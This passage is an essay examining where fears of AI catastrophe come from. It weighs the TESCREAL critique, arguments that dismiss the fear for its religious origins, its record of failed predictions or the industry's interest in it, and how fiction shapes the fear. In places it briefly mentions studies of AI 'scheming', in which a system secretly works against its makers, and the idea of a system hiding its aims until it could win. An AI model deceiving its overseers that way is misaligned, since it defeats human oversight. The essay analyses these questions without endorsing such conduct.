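Ahmed and colleagues illustrate how these fit together with an imaginary student who joins a university club, reads *Superintelligence*, visits the forums, and then takes a job building language models while reading safety papers in the evenings. This path does not depend on having seen films like *The Terminator*.

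Physicists also have clubs, prizes and careers advice, so the four mechanisms do not by themselves cast doubt on what the community believes. The community's separation from the rest of science is more worrying. Krueger collected the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not submitting papers to the main machine-learning conferences. The first, as quoted in Transformer, is "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Others say the subject moves too fast for them to wait for reviewers. That is fair, but a group that seldom faces hostile readers can stay wrong for a long time.

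### The charge of eugenics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on biased systems, and the philosopher Émile Torres wrote the other account. Torres also co-wrote the history of the three waves, and was a longtermist before becoming one of longtermism's fiercest critics. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, Gebru and Torres ask how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost any intellectual task, became a dominant goal in AI. They therefore mainly criticize the wish to build AGI, and treat the fear of it as part of the same set of ideas.

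"TESCREAL" stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists want humans or their descendants to spread through space and create new kinds of minds, and rationalists are the people around LessWrong. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the case that these movements belong together and descend from eugenics, the attempt to improve human heredity by controlling who has children:

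- Twentieth-century eugenicists first developed transhumanism, and the other movements grew out of it or share its members.
- All of them promise a paradise and warn of an apocalypse, and they expect AGI to bring one or the other.
- They share the eugenicists' preoccupation with IQ, and some leading figures have made discriminatory remarks.
- Very rich people, including Musk, Thiel and Bankman-Fried, have supported them.

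Gebru and Torres conclude that talk of existential risk lets companies call themselves guardians of humanity while they release harmful products. They argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, so engineers should build tools with a defined purpose. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adds that members of these movements are building AGI despite the threat of apocalypse, which has made them want to build it first, and that the "humanity" they hope to save leaves out Black and other marginalised people.

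The historical link has some basis. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But a link between the movements doesn't show that their arguments are linked, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* never mentions heredity. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports, without endorsing it, the stronger charge that all concern about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, is rooted in eugenics. That is implausible because Turing and Wiener had warned about machines long before the transhumanist community of the 1990s existed.

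The same source reports the suspicion that elites worry about extinction because they are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first". That could help explain what rich donors fund, but it doesn't explain the wider public's fears well, since about a third of Americans are seriously alarmed about extinction and most of them are not rich.

Ozy Brennan has written the fullest reply, *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*. Brennan's main complaint is that Torres mistakes assumptions shared by both sides of a debate for a shared creed. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays it will be responsible for deaths. Both men assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will decide the future, just as Republicans and Democrats both assume that citizens should vote. Many effective altruists also accept the warnings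 about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan concedes to the critics that people in Silicon Valley do share assumptions that outsiders would question.

Brennan also denies that the field depends on Bostrom's vast numbers. People who devote their careers to AI risk generally expect advanced AI within decades and think the danger is substantial. None of them, Brennan writes, thinks the chance is one in a billion but works on it anyway for the sake of countless digital minds. Anyone who expects AI to kill everyone in thirty years has reason to work on the problem even if they don't care about the distant future. The warning therefore doesn't require Bostrom's arithmetic, though the arithmetic may have influenced which causes donors chose.

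### What the researchers say persuaded them

People in the field usually explain its growth more simply. They read the arguments, found them convincing, and later saw experiments that bore them out. Transformer provides evidence for the first part, reporting that many of today's leading researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including his long novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, with bringing them into the field. The novel, in which Harry uses scientific reasoning to investigate magic, is probably the best example of a story that helped create AI safety, though it didn't do so by frightening readers with a monstrous machine.

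Experiments help explain why universities and governments came to take the field seriously, but they cannot explain how it began, because the Singularity Institute was already sixteen years old when the boat went round in circles. The field's members also disagree with each other. *Big Picture AI Safety (2024)* reports interviews with 17 experts, many of whom held the traditional view that the main danger is a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, but the interviewer found more opposition to such views than expected. Seventeen people are too few to represent the field, but their disagreement is evidence against calling it a creed.

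### The older fears beside the research field

The table sets the five cultural sources beside AI safety.

| Source | Cause of harm | Role of intention | Evidence offered | Remedy | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious apocalypse | Evil powers, then God's judgement | Central | A revelation | Faith and repentance | Believers |
| Malthus | Numbers outgrow food | None | Population figures and arithmetic | Fewer births | Scholars, later the general public |
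| *Frankenstein* and similar tales | Neglect, revolt, literal obedience or pride | Central, except in the literal servant | None, since they are stories | Care, restraint or a way to stop | Readers, theatre and film audiences |
| The atomic bomb | An order to attack, or a false alarm | Usually central | Tests and two destroyed cities | Treaties and control of materials | Governments and the public |
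| Environmental collapse | Many small, ordinary acts | None | Measurements | Regulation and treaties | Governments and the public |
| AI safety | Unintended goals, misuse or competition | Unnecessary, except in misuse | Arguments, later experiments | Better training, tests and limits on development | Researchers and donors, later governments and the public |

AI safety treats the role of intention more as Malthus and the environmental writers did than as most robot stories do. For roughly the field's first decade, its researchers mainly addressed people who might join or fund it, while nearly everyone else who thought about dangerous machines encountered them in films.

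One of the two largest differences is that most of the founders started from hope. Yudkowsky wanted the Singularity to come sooner, and Bostrom wrote a "Letter from Utopia" in the voice of a blissful posthuman. They came to fear AI because they thought it could do almost anything, including what they had hoped for. Victor Frankenstein also begins with high hopes, but he is a character in a warning that Shelley wrote. The atomic bomb scientists are a closer parallel, although many of them built the bomb because they feared that Germany would get it first.

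Partly because of this hope, most of the field wanted for years to build superintelligence safely rather than do without it. MIRI changed course in 2023 and now campaigns for the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares call for in their book. Gebru and Torres call the paradise and the apocalypse two sides of the same coin. That describes the founders well but the public less so, because respondents to Cave, Coughlan and Dihal's survey were more worried than excited by two of its four hopes.

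The other large difference is that researchers now study failures in real systems. If someone claims that a training method leaves a system with the wrong goal, other people can test the claim and may find it false, which nobody can do for the last judgement or *Frankenstein*. Warnings about the bomb and the ozone hole also came with measurements, so this difference separates AI safety from religion and fiction but not from the other scientific warnings.

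Observed failures are still easy to misread. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its makers, with research from fifty years ago on teaching apes language. Those researchers badly wanted the apes to talk, and read too much into a few striking episodes. In a passage that Transformer quotes, Summerfield's team warns that a close-knit group of worried researchers may over-interpret their results in the same way. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, go further and want researchers to turn from the worst conceivable outcome to how people and institutions actually use AI. The studies of failure cover only failures that people survived, so the claim that such failures could lead to extinction still depends on argument.

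Institutional and cultural histories each leave out what the other explains. Institutional histories record who founded what, who paid, and which arguments persuaded people, but they treat the public as if it had no ideas about AI before experts began addressing it in 2023. They cannot explain why so many people already imagined murderous machines, or why they imagined a rebellion rather than a badly chosen goal. Few of the British adults surveyed in 2018 had probably heard of MIRI, yet the idea of machines rising up worried them.

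Cultural histories can explain that picture, but they don't explain well why AI safety research began and grew when it did. *Frankenstein*, *R.U.R.* and the Book of Revelation were all in print in 1965, when Good described the intelligence explosion, but no research field followed. One began to form 35 years later, after transhumanists had met online and two of them had funded an institute. It grew quickly once effective altruists had money to give away and trained systems had begun to fail in ways that researchers could film.

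## Whether the origin of a fear counts against it

A fear that someone picks up from a film can still be justified. But critics often cite the history of the fear of AI as evidence against it. Some argue that it repeats an old religious story, some that earlier predictions of technological doom failed, and some that the AI industry spreads it for its own benefit.

### The argument from origin

A debunking argument starts from what explains why people hold a belief and concludes that they are not entitled to it. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, finds this structure in disputes about subjects as different as mathematics, colour and religion. Applied to AI, it runs:

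1. People believe that AI will cause a catastrophe because the idea fits an old story about the end of the world.
2. Whether an idea fits an old story has no bearing on whether it is true.
3. A belief is unjustified if people hold it for a reason that has no bearing on its truth.
4. So the belief that AI will cause a catastrophe is unjustified.

Thelot comes close to this argument by treating the warnings' likeness to prophecy as a reason to give them less weight in policy. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, names the philosophers Diane Proudfoot and Selmer Bringsjord among the critics who regard the Singularity as a religious idea, which others mock as the "rapture of the nerds". Bringsjord and his co-authors examined the arguments for the Singularity, found them inadequate, and concluded that its believers rely on faith, but they did not claim that it would never happen.

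Premise 1 is a psychological claim that is probably true of some people. It fits a viewer who knows about AI only from *The Terminator* much better than it fits a researcher who read Bostrom's arguments and then watched a trained system pursue the wrong goal. The extinction argument also shares only its vaguest features with Revelation, so its resemblance to an old story may not explain much even of the viewer's fear.

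Premise 2 is mostly right, though some stories last because they record common experience. People tell tales about servants who obey too literally partly because anyone who gives orders has had this problem. Such tales are some evidence that orders go wrong, but they don't show how often orders given to machines will.

The argument fails at premise 3. Judging a belief only by where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Jong and Visala, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*, describe it as confusing how people discover an idea with what justifies it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. The daydream is not evidence for the ring, which chemists accept because their measurements support it.

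Debunking arguments don't always commit this fallacy. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagined a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. If you learned that your belief came from such a pill, and you had no other reason for it, you should stop trusting it. The discovery wouldn't show that the belief was false, since Napoleon did lose, and you would be entitled to the belief again if you read a history of the battle.

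Premise 3 therefore needs an extra condition, that the believer has no independent evidence. With that condition, the argument works against someone whose only reason for fearing AI is a film or a sermon, but not against someone who has examined the arguments and experiments, whatever first interested them in the subject. Many people fall between these cases because they know little about AI but have heard that experts are worried. Whether their fear is justified depends on whether those experts deserve trust.

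An old story could also affect how people weigh evidence by making a weak argument feel familiar and therefore convincing, which is a good reason to check the argument again. James Hughes, in *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, thinks that millenarian habits of mind can lead people to underestimate a catastrophe, overestimate it, or treat it as inevitable. He wants people to recognise these habits so that they can separate well-grounded estimates of risk from inherited cultural assumptions.

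A scholar can compare fears about AI to religious beliefs without dismissing those fears. The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026) reports a debate in which Beth Singler compared the Singularity to the rapture. She said the issue was how people describe the dangers of AI, not whether AI is dangerous. Stephen Croft, a former Bishop of Oxford, replied that AI is already affecting warfare and health care, whatever religious language people use, and that politicians had failed to take warnings seriously for a decade.

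### What a resemblance is worth

Learning that a warning resembles an apocalypse could still make it somewhat less likely to be true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much less:

odds after = odds before × (share of true warnings with the resemblance ÷ share of false warnings with it)

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that people have issued 1,000 warnings about new technologies, of which 100 are true and 900 false. Before you know anything else about a warning, its chance of being true is 10 percent. You then learn that it describes the end of the world.

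| Invented assumption | True warnings with the feature | False warnings with it | Chance that a warning with it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of true and 80% of false warnings describe the end of the world | 80 | 720 | 80 ÷ 800 = 10% |
| 60% of true and 90% of false warnings do | 60 | 810 | 60 ÷ 870 = about 7% |
| 10% of true and 40% of false warnings promise that believers will be saved | 10 | 360 | 10 ÷ 370 = about 3% |

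A warning's apocalyptic form counts against it only to the extent that false warnings are more likely than true ones to take that form. If both are equally likely to take it, the form makes no difference.

Resembling an apocalypse can also count only slightly against a warning of human extinction. A true warning has to describe the end of the human world, so nearly all true warnings will have this resemblance. Suppose 100 of 1,000 warnings are true, and 90 of those resemble an apocalypse. Even if all 900 false warnings do too, 90 of the 990 warnings with the resemblance are true, or about 9 percent, down from 10 percent. A specific feature that the subject doesn't require, such as the rescue of believers in the last row of the table, can lower the probability much more. Roko's Basilisk has features of this kind, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not.

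If people repeat apocalyptic warnings because they enjoy them, false warnings will spread as easily as true ones. In that case, widespread fear of AI is poor evidence that AI is dangerous, but this does not weaken the reasons specialists give for their concern.

### The argument from failed predictions

Ben Landau-Taylor's essay in Palladium opens with the observation that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". His history suggests a simple argument:

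1. Since the First World War, people have repeatedly predicted that some technology would soon destroy civilisation.
2. All of those predictions failed.
3. The warning about AI is a prediction of the same kind.
4. So it will probably fail too.

Landau-Taylor thinks these predictions spread in much the same way each time. Intellectuals describe, usually correctly, something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some then use looser reasoning to suggest that it could happen within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the vivid version without the original cautions. After twenty or thirty years without a disaster, most people lose interest, though nobody has refuted the original claim.

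The former prime minister Stanley Baldwin, for example, told the British parliament in 1932 that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Bombing destroyed many cities in that war, but civilisation survived. According to Landau-Taylor, the war killed about 7 percent of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which was fought with pikes and muskets in the seventeenth century. In 1950 Leo Szilard described a cobalt bomb that would spread long-lasting radiation, and many people came to fear that such weapons could kill everyone on earth. No country built one, and Landau-Taylor adds that the weather would have spread the fallout too unevenly to kill everyone.

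He accepts that the destructive power of technology keeps growing and that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits. He does not draw the bold conclusion in step 4. He asks people not to believe a prediction of doom until someone has supplied every step of the argument, including the step from "possible" to "soon". This is a fair demand, and it suits his target better than blunter versions of the argument do. The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) calls "the end of the world is nigh" one of humanity's oldest catch cries. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan saying in 2025 that the idea of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong". Many people had found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing that August, but one disappointing product cannot refute a prediction about a date that has not yet arrived.

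Premise 2 counts too many different outcomes as failures. Some warnings prompted people to remove the danger, as with ozone. Pollution is another example, since Landau-Taylor himself writes that most wealthy countries made industry clean up in the 1970s. Filters and treatment plants solved much of the problem, but governments required them partly because people had raised the alarm. The famines Paul Ehrlich predicted are a better example of a failed warning.

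Other predictions, such as those of nuclear war, came closer to being right than a tally of failed predictions shows, because a year with a near miss counts the same as a year without one. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one officer's account, the captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, helped talk him out of firing it.

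Premise 3 raises the problem of the comparison class, which is the group of past cases that a person uses to judge a new one. Landau-Taylor's list includes about eight popular predictions: war with new weapons, nuclear explosions, fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the chance that the next prediction will come true after *n* failures in a row, if you begin with no idea how often such predictions succeed:

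1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, eight failed predictions give the next one a 1 in 10 chance of coming true. *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, by coincidence, gave about the same probability of human extinction when he left Anthropic. If the list also includes religious prophecies and reaches 100 failures, the chance falls to about 1 percent. Neither figure is a serious estimate of the danger from AI, because the rule assumes that every prediction has the same unknown chance of success. But the calculation shows that eight failures are weak evidence and that the result depends on which predictions are counted.

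Someone could also compare humanity with other species. Aeon reports that 99 percent of the species that have lived on earth are extinct, including more than five kinds of tool-using human relatives. This comparison makes extinction look normal, but it is a poor guide to the next decade because most of those species disappeared over millions of years. No comparison class fits well, because nobody has encountered a machine more intelligent than people.

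The past predictions of people who warn about AI also matter. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, notes that Yudkowsky once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". That is a good reason to distrust any dates he gives, and he now avoids giving them. But Shariatmadari adds that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right.

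Sceptics have made failed predictions as well. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander claims that Pinker, a psychologist, has been predicting since 2019 that AI would stop becoming more intelligent, and has been wrong with each new generation of systems. Alexander is Pinker's opponent in that dispute, so his summary may be unfair. If it is accurate, the argument from track record counts against Pinker's confidence as well as Yudkowsky's.

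### Why nobody records a true prediction of extinction

The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* reports that Enrico Fermi made joking bets before the first atomic test, including one on whether a burning atmosphere would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world.

The same problem affects every list of failed predictions of extinction. If a thousand planets each faced a danger with an even chance of killing everyone, about five hundred would survive, and their historians would record another false alarm. If the danger had been imaginary, historians on all thousand planets would have written the same thing. Survivors can only ever find a record in which every past prediction of extinction failed, though philosophers disagree about how much they can learn from the fact that they are alive.

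This is not a defence of every prediction of doom. People would survive a collapse of civilisation and could write about it, so the failure of Baldwin's prediction is ordinary evidence. Serious extinction risks should also usually come with smaller, more frequent disasters, which leave witnesses. Decades without serious harm from AI systems would be some reason to think the larger danger is small, but a weaker one if a capable system could hide its aims until it could win.

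### The argument from interest

Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the threat of extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". *Prospect* magazine published the article online on 7 October 2026, ahead of its November issue. Ball, a science writer, thinks that companies have taken advantage of a long history of stories about intelligent machines, and that politicians and journalists lack the means to challenge them. His argument can be set out as follows:

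1. AI companies gain if people believe that AI could destroy humanity, because the belief makes their products seem powerful and their staff seem uniquely qualified to discuss them.
2. The public holds the belief because the companies have spread it.
3. People should not trust a claim that comes from those who gain by it.
4. So the public has no good reason to hold the belief.

Premise 1 is partly true. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) also suggests that business motives, along with science fiction, may explain why people keep discussing general AI. But companies can lose from the belief too. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes a Reuters report that the biggest AI companies want less regulation and that government requirements could hurt their profits by delaying new models. A company might gain from vague talk about a distant danger but lose from a specific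 warning that leads to a pause.

Premise 2 is historically wrong if it means the industry invented the story. Turing, Wiener and Good gave their warnings decades before today's AI companies existed. O'Connell heard similar warnings in San Francisco, London and Oxford about ten years ago, when AI was still an abstract idea to most people. He wasn't persuaded, but the people he met plainly believed what they said. James Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, points out that Yudkowsky helped introduce the founders of DeepMind to their first funder, so in that case the person giving the warning came before the company. The industry did help the idea reach a much larger public, and Philip Ball's claim is stronger if he means only that.

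Some people have also risked money to give a warning. NDTV reported that Coxon left Anthropic before his shares in the company had vested. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares back. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, though he was 75 and had less of a career to lose.

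Such sacrifices are good evidence that people are sincere, but not that they are right. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), Philip Ball accepts that people in the industry now seem to believe the story themselves, but argues that working in AI makes them less reliable commentators. He has a point about selection, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to take jobs building it. Knowing how to train a model also doesn't make someone an expert on how governments or armies will use it. But people who build these systems know things about the systems' failures that outsiders don't.

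Premise 3 is reasonable for claims that people must take on trust. In The Point's *Dispatches from the present*, an essayist describes raising her estimate of the chance of extinction because one expert seemed free of the biases she suspected in others. She was right to consider his motives, since she was relying on his judgement. Motives matter much less when others can check the argument or experiment. People who dismiss the warnings can have motives too. Krishnan and his White House colleague David Sacks, who declared the warnings wrong, both came from technology investing.

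Objections to these fears that concern AI itself don't depend on anyone's motives. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* concedes that having extreme worries is not a sign of being wrong, but argues that language models cannot decide to kill anyone because they have no mind. This addresses the danger directly but may not be enough, because the enchanted broom in Goethe's poem floods a house without having a mind. Pinker argues that every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. If he is right, a superintelligence would be slower and less powerful than Yudkowsky expects.

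### The same arguments against optimism

Familiar stories can make a real danger look silly. Eden complained in 2016 that newspapers kept illustrating articles about AI with the metal face from *The Terminator*, which encouraged readers to mock an idea the researchers had not proposed. Someone who dismisses a warning because it sounds like a film makes the same mistake as someone who believes it for that reason, because both are judging it by the film instead of the evidence.

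Hopes about technology have a history too. Skidelsky (2024), in *What we should tell our grandchildren about AI*, observes that each common story about technology has a heaven and a hell. Computers, for example, could bring freedom or despotism. If the age of the fears is a reason to doubt them, there is the same reason to doubt the hopes.

The philosopher Karl Löwith argued in *Meaning in History* (1949) that the modern belief in progress is the Christian hope of salvation with God removed. Hans Blumenberg replied that people came to believe in progress partly because sciences such as astronomy had advanced. Blumenberg's defence is a good one, and AI researchers can defend their fears in the same way, by pointing to what they have observed. Optimists cannot fairly dismiss those fears because of their origin while rejecting Löwith's use of the same argument against progress.

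Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, found a similar problem in ethics. Some philosophers try to discredit particular moral beliefs by explaining how evolution produced them, but a broader version of the argument threatens all moral beliefs, including the ones those philosophers want to keep.

Critics can cite self-interest as easily against people who dismiss fears of AI as against people who voice them. Investors profit if the public thinks AI is safe, and ordinary people would like to think so. Shariatmadari reminds readers that they "have every incentive to disbelieve" Yudkowsky and Soares.

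### Good stories and fictional evidence

Two of the people most responsible for modern warnings about AI also warned against learning about the future from fiction. In 2002, Bostrom illustrated good-story bias by asking readers when they had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly died out, with no warning and nothing to replace it. Such a film would bore an audience, so people rarely come across the idea and may think it far-fetched.

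Under Bostrom's correction, a person who recognises the bias from fiction should think a war against robots less likely and a dull extinction more likely. He thought this might raise the total probability of existential disasters, because fiction leaves out so many of the dull ones. Recognising the influence of films is therefore not automatically a reason to worry less.

In a 2007 essay on what he called generalising from fictional evidence, Yudkowsky similarly objected to people bringing up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* in discussions of AI as if the films were past cases. Historians can learn from a real war because it happened, but a screenwriter chooses events to hold an audience's attention. Yudkowsky thought a film could mislead even people who knew it was invented, because they tend to start from its plot and ask how the real future might differ. The plot is only one of countless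 possibilities, and nobody has given a reason to start there.

Yudkowsky's own book with Soares relies heavily on invented stories. A reviewer in The Spectator Australia describes a six-page story about alien birds that keep stones in their nests, meant to explain how an intelligent creature could have strange values. The reviewer also notes that sceptics in the stories repeatedly scoff at a wiser, more worried character shortly before dying horribly. The bird story helps readers understand a possibility without showing that it is likely. The sceptics' deaths are harder to defend by Yudkowsky's 2007 standard, because he and Soares decided who would turn out to be right.
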